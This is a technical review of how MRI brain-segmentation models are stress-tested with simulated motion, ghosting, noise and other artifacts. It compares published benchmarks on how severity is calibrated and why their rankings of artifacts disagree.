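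One person compared every corrected real scan with every corrected simulated scan without knowing which was which. In 75% of the 64 comparisons, the real scan clearly had more artifacts left, and in the rest the two were similar. Wang, Klug and colleagues conclude that simulation makes correction look more effective than it is. The simulation omits non-rigid motion, field changes and spin history, which could explain the difference. But the correction method's network was trained on the collection that supplied the simulated scans, so some of the difference may arise because the real scans came from a different scanner.

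### Implicit data crimes

Starting from a finished image can also make undersampling look less harmful than it is. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron et al., 2022) showed this for methods that reconstruct undersampled scans. Scanner software often pads the measured k-space with zeros to produce an image with more pixels. When a researcher transforms the magnitude image back to k-space, the result looks complete, but the real measurements occupy only its center. Most undersampling masks sample the center most densely, so they keep a larger share of the real measurements than the stated acceleration suggests.

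If the padding doubles the length of each side of k-space, a mask that keeps 17% of all samples has a nominal acceleration factor of 6. It keeps 24% of the measured samples if it moderately favors the center and 38% if it strongly favors the center, so the true acceleration factors are 4.1 and 2.6.

Shimron and colleagues tested compressed sensing, dictionary learning (which builds images from small patterns learned from the scan itself) and a neural network on knee scans at fourfold acceleration. Double padding lowered the measured error by 26% to 42%. JPEG compression had a similar effect because it removes detail that is hard to reconstruct. At the strongest compression, the error fell by 15% to 39% at fourfold acceleration and by as much as 67% at twofold, although the paper's abstract gives the largest improvement as 48%. The reference image had gone through the same processing, so the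 measured error did not include the lost detail. Networks trained on padded data performed up to 47% worse on unpadded data.

Padding can also weaken a motion stress test. With TorchIO 1's average cuts, the middle 60 of 180 lines come from the unmoved head. If the scanner doubled the number of lines by padding, only the central 90 are real measurements, and two thirds of those come from the unmoved head instead of one third. Shimron and colleagues recommend checking k-space for padding and cropping it out.

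Raw data can have a related problem. *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025) examines public k-space that looks fully sampled but includes lines filled in by parallel imaging. A method tested on such data scores better if it reproduces lines that another algorithm calculated. If the test mask keeps exactly the lines that the scanner measured, a method that fills in the rest with the same interpolation would show no error. The paper's bound on the error predicted the error's pattern in a small simulated object with four coils, but it covers only linear methods, not neural networks. Singh and colleagues' motion-free scans also had two of every three lines filled in this way.

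### When magnitude images are good enough

The case for magnitude-based simulation is strongest when the model under test takes magnitude images, as most segmentation models do. The model never receives phase or coil data, so their absence matters only if it changes the visible artifact. Based on a comparison with scans of volunteers who nodded on instruction, Olsson and colleagues argue that such simulations are reasonably realistic if the tester knows how the head moved and how the scanner filled k-space. They accept that simulations from multi-coil data would be more realistic, but large population studies rarely provide such data.

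*Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (Vaish, Meister and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for making controlled changes to finished images. A simulated change isolates one cause of a drop in performance, whereas two real datasets differ in many ways at once, which makes a drop between them hard to explain.

The case for using magnitude-only data is much weaker for methods that work in k-space. Spieker and colleagues call it questionable for these methods and note that some applications, such as separating fat from water, require phase. They also object to simulators that leave the center of k-space untouched, because methods trained on such data may not generalize to real movement. TorchIO 1 leaves the center untouched to keep the labels aligned, so this objection would apply even if it started from raw data.

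Using simulated scans to compare methods is easier to defend than using them to measure how well any one method works. Wang, Klug and colleagues consider simulated motion useful for such comparisons despite its bias. Shimron and colleagues agree that relative comparisons on processed data are sometimes useful, but they warn that readers compare acceleration factors across papers as absolute numbers. Readers may do the same with a segmentation model's Dice score at "sixfold acceleration", even if the true factor was 2.6 because of padding.

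## Running a stress test: a brain tumor model

To run a stress test, the tester needs a finished segmentation model, a set of clean scans that played no part in its training, and an expert's outline for each scan. For each fault, the tester then takes these steps:

1. Choose several severity levels, starting from zero.
2. Fix the random seed for each patient.
3. Add the fault, and no other, to every scan at every level.
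4. Run the altered scans through the usual preprocessing and the model.
5. Compute the Dice score against the original outline.
6. Look at the scans that lost the most.

The seed determines the random numbers behind an artifact. If a patient's draw is a nod of 0.4 times the maximum, a fixed seed gives a nod of 6° when the maximum is 15° and 18° when it is 45°. The nod happens at the same moment in the scan, so only the size of the movement changes. With a new draw at each level, chance could make the artifact weaker at a severe level than at a mild one. But a fixed seed tests only one pattern of movement per patient, so the whole test is worth repeating with a few other seeds.

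The run at level zero is a control because many tests move a scan to a standard grid and back, which blurs it slightly even if the tester adds no artifact. The tester can reuse the outline only if the artifact leaves the head in place.

### Seven faults in one model

Wang and colleagues ran an early full test of this kind in 2022. Their model was a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network that shrinks an image to find broad patterns and then enlarges it to draw borders. It was trained on scans from 169 patients in the 2018 edition of BraTS, a competition in outlining gliomas (tumors of the brain's supporting tissue). The test set had 34 glioblastomas, the most aggressive gliomas, and 44 low-grade gliomas, which are usually fainter on scans.

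Each exam has four sequences: a T1-weighted scan, another after an injection of contrast agent, a T2-weighted scan, and a FLAIR scan, which suppresses the signal from fluid so that the swelling around a tumor stands out. The model takes all four and outlines the whole tumor, including the swelling.

BraTS scans come without a skull, so Wang and colleagues added an artificial one, a bright band between 3 and 10 voxels outside the brain, before simulating each fault and removed it afterwards. To simulate motion, they assembled a composite k-space from the clean scan and ten randomly moved copies. Three of the seven faults arise in processing rather than in the scanner: a skull left in by the software, a sequence misaligned with the others, and a mislabeled sequence. The table gives the average Dice scores at the strongest settings. For tests that altered one sequence at a time, the table shows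 the results for FLAIR.

| Fault | Sequences affected | Glioblastoma | Low-grade glioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.907 | 0.868 |
| Aliasing | FLAIR | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Leftover skull | All | 0.890 | 0.832 |
| Signal loss near metal | All | 0.850 | 0.791 |
| Bias field | All | 0.768 | 0.663 |
| Motion | FLAIR | 0.720 | 0.603 |
| Misalignment | FLAIR | 0.666 | 0.523 |
| Wrong label | FLAIR | 0.492 | 0.151 |

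The scores of the top quarter of models in the 2018 competition differed by less than 0.025. The losses from motion on FLAIR were at least seven times as large.

FLAIR mattered far more than the other sequences. The same motion on the contrast-enhanced scan lowered the score by only 0.013 for glioblastomas. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the swelling that appears bright in FLAIR, and that a model that outlines each part of the tumor separately might depend more on the contrast-enhanced scan.

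A wrong label lowered the score more than any scanner fault, and it can easily happen. Wang and colleagues cite a T1-weighted scan named "Ax T1 Flair", which a keyword search would mistake for a FLAIR scan, though a radiologist would notice the error immediately. When a T1-weighted scan replaced FLAIR, the score fell to 0.49 for glioblastomas and 0.22 for low-grade gliomas. (The 0.151 in the table is presumably for the T2-weighted scan.)

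The order of the other faults depends partly on the settings. Bias fields affected all four sequences while motion affected only one, and eight aliased copies are not necessarily as severe as a 45° nod. The result for wrong labels is easier to interpret because a wrong label has no severity level.

Rotation alone lowered the score for glioblastomas by 0.168 and translation alone by 0.149, but the two together lowered it by only 0.187. Wang and colleagues call the effect additive, though additive effects would total 0.317. Most of the harm probably occurs as soon as parts of k-space no longer match, and moving the head farther adds little. Translations of at most 6 mm (according to the paper's text) or 12 mm (according to its list of settings) did nearly as much damage as rotations of up to 45°.

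### Many small losses or a few failures

The spread between patients helps show whether a lower average comes from similar losses on every tumor or large losses on a few. Signal loss near metal lowered the average for glioblastomas by only 0.057, to 0.850, but the standard deviation between patients rose from 0.043 to 0.172. If every tumor had lost about the same amount, the standard deviation would hardly have changed. If the model had missed two of the 34 tumors completely and outlined the rest as well as before, the average would have been 0.854 and the standard deviation about 0.22. The actual results look more like the second case.

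The median is even less sensitive to rare failures. *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model* tested a model for head and neck cancer on 50 patients. Blur, ghosting and rigid motion changed the median Dice score by less than 0.05, but the change could be that small even if the model had missed the tumor in several patients. Spikes and bias fields did the most harm, especially to the outlines of lymph nodes, and occasionally caused the model to miss a whole structure.

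A small drop in score may also mean that the simulation is too crude. Leaving the entire artificial skull in place lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' model by only 0.018 for glioblastomas and 0.036 for low-grade gliomas. Yet failed skull removal had caused errors when they used BraTS algorithms on scans from another dataset. They attribute the small drop to the simplicity of their artificial skull, and recommend using scans that still include the real skull.

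### How extreme is a 45° nod?

The choice of severity is the weak point of this test. At the strongest setting, the simulated head nods by up to 45° in either direction and turns sideways by up to 11.25°. A head coil leaves little room for such a nod, and a patient who moved that far would probably get a second scan.

Other simulations are much milder. Wang, Klug and colleagues simulate mild motion with one movement of up to 5° and severe motion with three of up to 15°, with smaller random movements in the other directions. *Motion Artifact-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning for 3D Brain MRI Motion Artifact Reduction* (2026) trains a correction network on scans with ten movements of up to 2° and 2 mm each.

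Rotation and translation are easier to compare as a single distance. Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2026), in *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI*, use the root-mean-square (RMS) deviation, which is roughly how far a typical point in the head moves between two positions. They treat the head as a sphere with a radius of 82.5 mm. For a rotation by an angle θ about its center, the deviation is

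82.5 mm · √(8/5) · sin(θ/2)

This gives 1.8 mm for 2°, 4.6 mm for 5°, 14 mm for 15° and 40 mm for 45°. Bricout and colleagues simulated values from almost zero to 4 mm. Even the mildest setting in the tumor test, with nods of up to 3.75°, reaches 3.4 mm.

Wang and colleagues used extreme settings because they wanted to test the model to failure, whereas many other simulations produce artifacts for software to correct. Finding the point where a model fails can help a hospital choose between two models. But a score of 0.603 at 45° is almost no help in predicting how well the model would perform on routine patients.

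### Smaller movements can do more harm

Realistic movement can also harm segmentation. *Assessing Lesion Segmentation Bias of Neural Networks on Motion Corrupted Brain MRI* (Mathai, Wang and Cross, 2020) had already tested five networks with far smaller movements. It divided 259 patients with high-grade gliomas into four groups: no added motion, mild (1° and 2 voxels), moderate (2° and 3 voxels) and severe (3° and 4 voxels). The networks received only the contrast-enhanced T1 scan and outlined the tumor's core, without the swelling.

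All five networks trained on clean scans scored lower when motion was added to the test set. The smallest drop was from 0.66 to 0.55. The network with the highest score on clean scans, 0.70, fell to 0.40, the lowest score with motion. These scores are averages over all 81 test scans, including 20 without added motion. If the scores on those 20 did not change, the average loss on the other 61 was between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on the network.

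In the later test, a nod of up to 45° on the same type of scan lowered the score for glioblastomas by just 0.013. The inputs probably explain much of this smaller drop, because that model still had three clean sequences and the five networks had none. The target also differed, and the contrast-enhanced scan gives more information about the core than about the swelling. So a result for "motion" applies only to a particular combination of model, inputs and target.

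Some of the drop in score may come from the expert outlines used as the reference. Mathai and colleagues left these unchanged and acknowledge a slight mismatch with the moved images. If the simulated motion left the head 4 mm from its original position, even a perfect outline of a round tumor 3 cm across would score only 0.80 against the unchanged outline.

Their design also makes it hard to compare levels, because each patient appears at only one. The severe group might have had more difficult tumors than the mild group. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every patient at every level.

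### Matching severity to real scans

Testers often choose the strength of simulated artifacts by eye. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) did this in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, using seven artifacts at five levels each, and warn that the levels are not clinical grades. They added the artifacts to scans of 95 Nigerian patients with gliomas and tested TumorSynth, a model that outlines both the tumor and the healthy tissue. Ghosting degraded the outlines the most, with average Dice scores of 0.79 at the mildest level and 0.69 at the strongest. In some scans the model marked ghosts outside the head as tissue.

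Mielcarz and colleagues produced the ghosts by weakening every third line of k-space, to 70% of its strength at the mildest level and 45% at the strongest. If we ignore the special role of the central line, this gives two ghosts, each with a weight of 0.10 at the mildest level and 0.18 at the strongest. Without knowing how often real scans have ghosts of this strength, a hospital can't tell whether a score of 0.79 is a problem. The score measures how closely each output matched the model's own output on the clean scan, rather than accuracy, so a model that made the same mistake on both scans would score 1.

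*Measure Before You Repair* (Sefercioglu, Unal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tie artifact severity to radiologists' judgments. The study used scans of 30 people from MR-ART, a public dataset in which healthy adults lay still for one scan and moved during two others. Radiologists had graded the 60 scans with movement as good (10), medium (17) or unusable (33).

For each of these scans, Sefercioglu and colleagues measured how much higher the image's entropy was than that of the same person's still scan. This entropy rises when signal spreads from bright structures into dark areas, as it does with motion. They then added simulated motion of many strengths to the still scans, each time measuring the rise in entropy and the damage, defined as the RMS change in brightness across the brain as a fraction of white-matter brightness. The two measures were closely related (correlation 0.92), so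 the researchers could fit a straight line and read off the simulated damage that corresponds to each real scan.

| Level | Damage | Basis in the real scans |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.019–0.028 | Second quarter of the medium scans |
| Moderate | 0.028–0.033 | Third quarter of the medium scans |
| Borderline | 0.033–0.055 | From there to the median unusable scan |

A real scan with a damage of 0.033 was as likely to be unusable as usable, so this is a natural place to divide the results of a stress test. The model needs to work on scans with less damage, because a radiologist would probably accept them. A hospital would often repeat a scan with more damage, so the model's errors on those scans matter mainly where nobody checks the images first.

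The method is limited because two artifacts that raise entropy equally may affect a model very differently. The line was also fitted to one simulator, so anyone using another would have to fit it again. Sefercioglu and colleagues had no clinical grades for ghosting and spikes, so they reused the damage scale for motion. They handled bias fields more directly, by staying within the range of fields that N4 had removed from real scans.

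### Weighting by frequency

Calibration shows what a level looks like in practice but not how often it occurs. More than half of the moving scans from MR-ART were unusable because the volunteers moved on purpose. To estimate a model's average loss in a hospital, the tester has to weight each level by its frequency there:

expected loss = Σ (share of scans at the level) × (clean Dice score − Dice score at the level)

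Krag and colleagues found motion artifacts in 47 of 819 FLAIR-type sequences (5.7%) from patients with suspected stroke. If motion were equally common in low-grade glioma exams, and always as severe as the strongest setting in the tumor test, the average Dice score would fall by only 0.015. A wrong label lowers the score by 0.717, so wrong labels in about 2% of exams would cause the same average loss.

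The frequencies vary widely with age. *Age, Motion, Medical, and Psychiatric Associations With Incidental Findings in Brain MRI* reports that radiologists noted motion in 32.9% of five-year-olds, 11.4% of twelve-year-olds and 3.8% of sixteen-year-olds. In *Clinical Impact of Ultrafast Cranial MRI Implementation in Children*, 27.7% of exams in children under six had mild artifacts and 40.1% had pronounced ones. If a model's score fell by 0.02 with mild artifacts and 0.10 with pronounced ones, its expected loss would be 0.046 in the children under six, but no more than 0.004 in the sixteen-year-olds.

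Only one of the exams in young children was inadequate for diagnosis, so the word "pronounced" needs care. Two studies can use similar words for very different images, which is another reason to measure severity on a common scale. Software could do this for a whole hospital. Bricout and colleagues used motion simulated with TorchIO to train a network to estimate the RMS deviation from the image alone. On MR-ART, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the radiologists' grades. That seems good enough to estimate a rough distribution of severity, though the network becomes less accurate as motion increases.

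The risk from an error also depends on how easy it is to detect, not just on its frequency and severity. Software can often detect a wrong label from the information stored with the scan, but slight motion in one sequence may go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues borrow a method from aviation and nuclear engineering, failure modes and effects analysis, that rates each possible failure on all three factors, though their own test covers only severity.

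Averages over all patients also understate the harm to those who moved. Krag and colleagues calculated that motion accounted for 12% of their stroke tool's errors on bleeding, 3% on blocked vessels and 2% on tumors. Removing all motion would therefore have left most of these errors, even though the tool was much less accurate about bleeding in the patients who moved.

### Infants under rising motion

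Severe settings may be realistic for infants. Of the ultrafast exams in children up to a year old, 56.0% had pronounced artifacts. In *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation*, Dibble, Savardi and colleagues (2025) tested LODi, a network that outlines seven brain structures in children up to the age of two. They randomly picked 120 of their 1,219 test scans and added motion with Shaw and colleagues' method, multiplying the size of the random movements by a factor α. They report that the network was robust as α increased.

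The result is plausible because part of the network works on a reduced copy of the scan and learned the general layout of the brain from scans of adults, and coarse shapes survive most movement. The network's training also included artificial ghosting, blur and bias fields, which may have helped, but it did not include simulated motion.

The reference outlines came from Infant FreeSurfer, a program for analyzing infant brain scans, rather than from experts. The Dice scores therefore measure agreement with another program, including its mistakes. This matters less when comparing scores as α increases, because the reference stays the same.

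The factor α is harder to interpret, since it has no unit and no link to how infants move. Existing calibrations can't be applied directly to infants. The volunteers in MR-ART were adults, and Bricout and colleagues trained their motion estimator on scans from a study of people aged 5 to 21. An infant's head is smaller, so the same rotation moves its edge less, and gray and white matter have much less contrast at around six to nine months. The tester would need infant scans graded by radiologists to find out which values of α match the motion found in scans at a children's hospital.

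## K-space artifacts compared with pixel noise and blur

Many robustness tests of medical image models use only noise, blur and contrast changes, which computer vision researchers first used to test models on photographs. These pixel-space corruptions take a few lines of code and no knowledge of the scanner. But motion and ghosting alter an image differently, so a model that is robust to one kind of corruption may still fail on the other.

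Noise is independent from voxel to voxel, so averaging neighboring voxels removes most of it. The first layer of a U-Net typically combines blocks of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 brightness units, the average of those 27 voxels has a typical error of 10/√27, or about 1.9. A ghost that adds 10 units to every voxel in the block is no larger than the noise in any single voxel, on average, but it leaves an error of 10 in the block's average.

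Blur removes detail and adds nothing. A Gaussian blur with a width of σ voxels multiplies each k-space sample by exp(−2π²σ²k²/N²), where k is the distance from the center and N is the number of samples along the axis. With σ = 1, the finest stripes keep 0.7% of their contrast, stripes twice as wide keep 29%, and stripes four times as wide keep 73%.

Ghosts keep the borders and texture of real anatomy, so a network may respond to them as it would to tissue. Motion artifacts can look like blur or ghosting, depending on the size and timing of the motion.

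### Rician noise

Thermal noise enters the k-space samples, but adding it to the finished image is a fair shortcut. The Fourier transform of independent Gaussian noise is again independent Gaussian noise, with a real and an imaginary part. Taking the magnitude then changes its distribution to one called Rician:

noisy(x) = √[(I(x) + n₁)² + n₂²]

Here I is the clean image, and n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. Mielcarz and colleagues point out that this formula, unlike ordinary Gaussian noise, creates a positive noise floor in dark regions.

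With Rician noise of σ = 10, white matter with a true value of 100 averages 100.5, almost unchanged. Dark fluid with a value of 10 averages 15.5, and air with a value of 0 averages 12.5. The difference between fluid and air therefore shrinks from 10 to 3. Strong Rician noise lowers the contrast between dark structures as well as making them grainy.

A finished scan also has its own noise. In bright tissue, the variances of independent noise add, so adding simulated noise with a standard deviation of 4 to a scan whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 gives a total standard deviation of 5. Two scans with the same simulated noise can therefore differ in quality.

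### Eleven corruptions and three structures

Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022), in *ROOD-MRI*, tested both kinds of corruption on the same networks. (The journal *NeuroImage* published the study in 2023.) They trained a U-Net for each of three tasks:

- outlining the hippocampus, a small structure involved in memory, on T1-weighted scans;
- outlining the lateral ventricles, the large fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, on T1-weighted scans;
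- outlining white-matter lesions, bright patches that are common in old age and vascular disease, on FLAIR scans.

The test sets had 52, 132 and 159 scans. Boone and colleagues excluded scans with visible artifacts, ran N4 on the rest, and used only mirror flips as augmentation in training. They then applied 11 transforms to the test scans, each at five severity levels. Two of these moved or deformed the head, and they applied the same change to the expert's outline. The others were Rician noise, Gaussian smoothing, two contrast changes, two kinds of lower resolution, TorchIO's bias field and ghosting, and motion simulated with Shaw and colleagues' method.

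To reduce five levels to one number, Boone and colleagues calculate a weighted mean loss of Dice score:

loss = Σ wₛ · (D₀ − Dₛ) / Σ wₛ, with s = 1 to 5 and wₛ = (2/3)ˢ

D₀ is the average Dice score on clean scans, and Dₛ is the average at corruption level s. The mildest level counts for 38% of the result and the strongest for 8%, because severe corruption is rarer in practice. A model whose Dice score drops by 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 at the five levels has a weighted loss of 0.09.

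| Corruption | Hippocampus | Ventricles | White-matter lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smoothing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Contrast expansion | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Contrast compression | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Motion | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Ghosting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Lower resolution, all axes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Lower resolution, one axis | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
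| Bias field | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The clean scores were 0.86, 0.95 and 0.86. Moving or deforming the head cost at most 0.04.

The average Dice score fell abruptly as noise increased, dropping by at least half in all three tasks when the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.16 to 0.32 times that of the image. In one patient with many lesions, the network marked nothing on the example slice at noise levels of 0.32 and above, although a trained reader could still outline the lesions at 0.80.

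The other losses depend heavily on the target. Contrast compression reduces differences between bright tissues and increases those between dark ones. It therefore hides lesions, which are bright on FLAIR, but hardly affects the ventricles, which are dark on T1. The loss from ghosting was three times as large for lesions as for the other two structures.

### Ghost skulls labeled as lesions

Most of the transforms mainly made the networks miss tissue, but ghosting also made the lesion network mark lesions that did not exist. On FLAIR scans, white-matter lesions often form bright bands beside the ventricles, and the ghost of a skull is also a bright band. Where the ghost fell next to the ventricles, the network labeled it as a lesion. Boone and colleagues saw this in many scans, most often when TorchIO was set to produce two ghosts and the ghost skulls lined up with real lesions.

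The geometry helps explain this. At a setting of two, TorchIO removes every second plane of k-space, which displaces the copy by half the field of view. For a head 180 mm long in a 256 mm field of view, the copy wraps around, and its edges cross the brain about 38 mm in front of and behind the center. Both positions are near the ends of the ventricles, where such lesions are common.

Independent noise almost never lines up into a bright band several centimeters long, so it does not produce this error. Smoothing caused different false positives, in which the networks labeled the patient's real skull as lesions and the sinuses as ventricles. A brain mask could remove those errors because they lie outside the brain, but it would not remove a ghost skull across the white matter.

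Boone and colleagues argue that false positives are also harder to catch in routine use. A network that misses every lesion reports a volume of zero, which stands out. But if a patient has 10 ml of lesions, and the network misses 4 ml and marks 4 ml of ghost as lesion, the reported volume is correct even though the Dice score is only 0.60.

The damage from ghosting also varied more from patient to patient than the damage from noise. It raised the standard deviation of the lesion Dice scores by a weighted average of 0.13, compared with 0.06 for noise. This is consistent with ghosting's effect depending on where the copy falls in the image.

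### Why the losses do not rank the artifacts

Boone and colleagues set the severity levels by eye, using many examples and their experience of scans from several hospitals, because few measurements exist of how much real scans vary. This procedure doesn't ensure that level 3 noise is as strong as level 3 motion, so noise may not be the most dangerous of these corruptions, even though the table might suggest it is.

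Boone and colleagues' noise was probably very strong. They measured it in units of the whole image's standard deviation, which is about a third of white-matter brightness if the head fills a third of the image and has an average brightness of 70% of white matter. Level 1 is then about 5% of white-matter brightness, level 2 about 11% and level 5 about 27%. Sefercioglu and colleagues based their simulated noise on clinical grades, which gave a total standard deviation of 3.0% to 6.1% of white-matter brightness. By this rough estimate, only Boone and colleagues' mildest level is within the clinical range, and the steep fall in Dice score happens above it.

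The choice of levels then largely determines the weighted loss. A network that kept its full score at level 1 and scored zero from level 2 upward would have a loss of 0.59 for the ventricles, not far above the actual 0.52. If all five levels had been below 6%, the same network might have looked robust to noise.

Boone and colleagues varied the severity of ghosting by changing the number of ghosts. In TorchIO, more ghosts produce a weaker artifact, so these steps do not measure strength as the steps for noise do.

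Three benchmarks from 2026 show how much the ranking can change:

- In Mielcarz and colleagues' test, which mixed k-space and pixel-space corruptions, ghosting came first, noise second and spikes third.
- Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, used noise, blur, contrast changes and bias fields on 271 brain tumor cases. The strongest bias field lowered the average Dice score from 0.900 to 0.882, and blur also had a visible effect, but noise had almost none.
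- Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, applied eight pixel-space corruptions to computer-generated brains with tumors. Noise and contrast changes did by far the most harm.

The noise levels account for part of the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation of the noise | Effect on Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues | 0.16–0.80 of the image's | Falls by at least half between 0.16 and 0.32 |
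| Shet and colleagues | 0.05–0.20 of the brain's | Almost none |
| Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal | 0.15–1.40, after normalization | From 0.99 to below 0.10 |
| Mielcarz and colleagues | 0.07–0.15 of the full brightness range | Second-largest loss |

Differences in training account for some of the rest. Shet and colleagues used nnU-Net, a program that configures and trains a U-Net for each new dataset. Vaish and colleagues list Gaussian noise and blur among the changes that nnU-Net makes to its training scans by default, so Shet and colleagues' network had already been trained on similar changes, while Boone and colleagues' networks had not.

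In Mielcarz and colleagues' test, ghosting caused the largest loss even though the noise was strong. White matter cannot be brighter than the top of the brightness range, so even their mildest noise was at least 7% of white-matter brightness, which is above the clinical range. But the ghosting may also have been unrealistically strong.

The names of corruptions also need checking. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal include one called motion, which smears the finished image along a straight line of 3 to 13 pixels, as in a photograph from a shaken camera. Their better network still scored 0.962 on it at the middle severity level. The smearing produces no ghosts or doubled outlines, so the score shows robustness to blur.

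### A comparison at equal strength

A fair comparison needs a common unit of strength. Sefercioglu and colleagues' damage scale, the RMS change in brightness relative to white matter, would work. They built it to test software that repairs scans, but a tester could use it for segmentation as follows:

1. Choose a few target values, such as 0.02, 0.033 and 0.05.
2. For each clean scan and each corruption, fix the random draw and make a corrupted copy.
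3. Rescale the copy's overall brightness to fit the clean scan, then measure the RMS change inside the brain.
4. Raise or lower the corruption's strength until the change equals the target.
5. Run the same trained model on every copy, and count missed and falsely marked voxels separately as well as computing the Dice score.
6. Compare the corruptions within each patient.

The rescaling in step 3 matters because some transforms, such as removing k-space planes, darken the whole image. The model's own normalization undoes most of this darkening, so it should not count as damage.

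At a target RMS change of 0.033, noise would have a standard deviation of about 3.3% of white-matter brightness. If a single ghost of weight w covers half of the brain with tissue averaging 80% of white-matter brightness, and adds directly to the signal there, it causes an RMS change of 0.8 · w · √0.5, so w would be about 6%. Mielcarz and colleagues' mildest setting had two ghosts of about 10% each.

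Corruptions with equal RMS change can differ in local strength. Noise at 3.3% of white-matter brightness affects all parts of the brain equally. If a ghost of the skull concentrates the same RMS change in 5% of the brain's voxels, it alters them by about 15% of white-matter brightness, which may be enough to resemble a lesion. If a model then performed worse under ghosting than under noise, the cause would be the ghost's structure rather than a higher severity setting.

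The result would still depend on how severity is measured. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used radiologists' judgment instead. The benchmark tests 40 AI models that take both images and text on 24,894 questions about medical images. For each of 18 kinds of degradation, three radiologists viewed a continuous range of strengths and marked one threshold where the diagnostic features were still intact and another where diagnosis was difficult but possible. Overall, the models' accuracy fell from clean images to the first threshold and again to the second.

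This method matches corruptions by their effect on people, which is a sensible standard for software that works alongside them. It would probably make noise look more harmful than the RMS method does, because radiologists can read very noisy images, and a network that fails at much lower noise levels would score badly. If ghosting did more harm than noise under both methods, the ranking would be fairly convincing for that model and target.

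### Does robustness carry over?

Boone and colleagues added noise to training scans to examine whether a model that withstands noise also withstands motion, which would make testing much simpler. Adding noise of up to 0.80 of the image's standard deviation to only a tenth of the training samples reduced the hippocampus network's loss under noise from 0.38 to 0.01. The protection ended at the strongest noise used in training. A network trained with noise up to 0.32 failed soon after the noise exceeded that level.

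The hippocampus network also became more robust to motion, ghosting, smoothing and contrast expansion, none of which it was trained on. The same training did not consistently help with the ventricles or lesions. A tester therefore can't assume that noise augmentation protects against motion, even with the same architecture and simulator.

Training on all 11 transforms worked better, but unevenly. Averaged over all the transforms, the loss fell from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus and from 0.13 to 0.03 for the ventricles, but only from 0.18 to 0.08 for lesions. For lesions, the loss fell from 0.45 to 0.06 under noise, but only from 0.28 to 0.19 under ghosting and from 0.12 to 0.10 under motion. Even after training on ghosts, about two thirds of the loss under ghosting remained. One plausible reason is that a ghost of the skull can look so much like a lesion that the nearby voxels are not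 enough to tell them apart.

Some weaknesses make a model perform worse under several corruptions at once. Boone and colleagues normally trained their networks on 96 mm cubes cut from the scans, but for comparison they trained others on 32 mm cubes, which show much less of the surrounding anatomy. The table gives the weighted losses for the large cubes and then the small ones.

| Corruption | Hippocampus | Ventricles | White-matter lesions |
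|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.27 → 0.36 | 0.26 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.37 |
| Motion | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.10 → 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| Ghosting | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.18 | 0.29 → 0.29 |

For the hippocampus and ventricles, small cubes made the network more vulnerable to both blur and motion. Both corruptions destroy fine detail, and a network given only a small region has little other information to use. In one patient, motion that was hard to notice lowered the ventricle score from 0.96 to 0.88 with large cubes and from 0.93 to 0.46 with small ones. A blur test would have revealed this problem, but it would have been misleading for lesions, where small cubes increased the loss under blur but not under motion.

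Mielcarz and colleagues found similar exceptions in five pretrained networks that convert a whole brain scan into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. They measured how much each corruption changed the relationships between the scans' lists. One network, Neuro-SimCLR, was fairly stable under ghosting but much less stable under noise. Spikes strongly affected four of the five networks but only moderately harmed the separate tumor model.

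Training methods that do not imitate any particular artifact can protect against many at once. Vaish and colleagues applied 14 transforms to heart and prostate scans. Their set was similar to Boone and colleagues' but added spikes and undersampling. Standard nnU-Net training gave only partial protection against ghosting, motion, spikes, undersampling and bias fields. Models trained this way also lost some performance under Rician noise and smoothing, perhaps because the test levels exceeded those in training.

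They then added MixUp, which blends two training scans and their labels, and Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation, which adds a random stripe pattern similar to the effect of a weak spike. Together, the two methods raised the average Dice score on the altered heart scans from 0.801 to 0.862. A third method, CutMix, replaces parts of a training scan with parts of another. The table shows its results on prostate scans, including unaltered scans from a separate collection.

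| Added to standard training | Clean scans | Altered scans | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.825 | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| MixUp and Fourier augmentation | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.732 |
| CutMix | 0.840 | 0.718 | 0.772 |

CutMix gave the worst result on simulated corruptions and the best on the separate collection. That collection differs in its patients and scan settings, not specifically in artifacts, so the two tests measure different things. The first two columns also use data from only 19 patients. Still, choosing the model with the best score on simulated artifacts would have given a worse model for the other hospital's scans.

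### Equal on clean scans, far apart on bad ones

The heart networks were almost equally accurate on clean scans, with average Dice scores of 0.925 under standard training and 0.921 with the two added methods, but their scores differed by 0.061 on altered scans. Architecture can have a similar effect. Boone and colleagues compared their U-Net with UNETR, which replaces the first half of a U-Net with a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of an image.

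| Task | Clean, U-Net | Clean, UNETR | Empty results, U-Net | Empty results, UNETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.86 | 0.87 | 7.4% | 0.3% |
| Ventricles | 0.96 | 0.97 | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| White-matter lesions | 0.86 | 0.86 | 6.1% | 1.7% |

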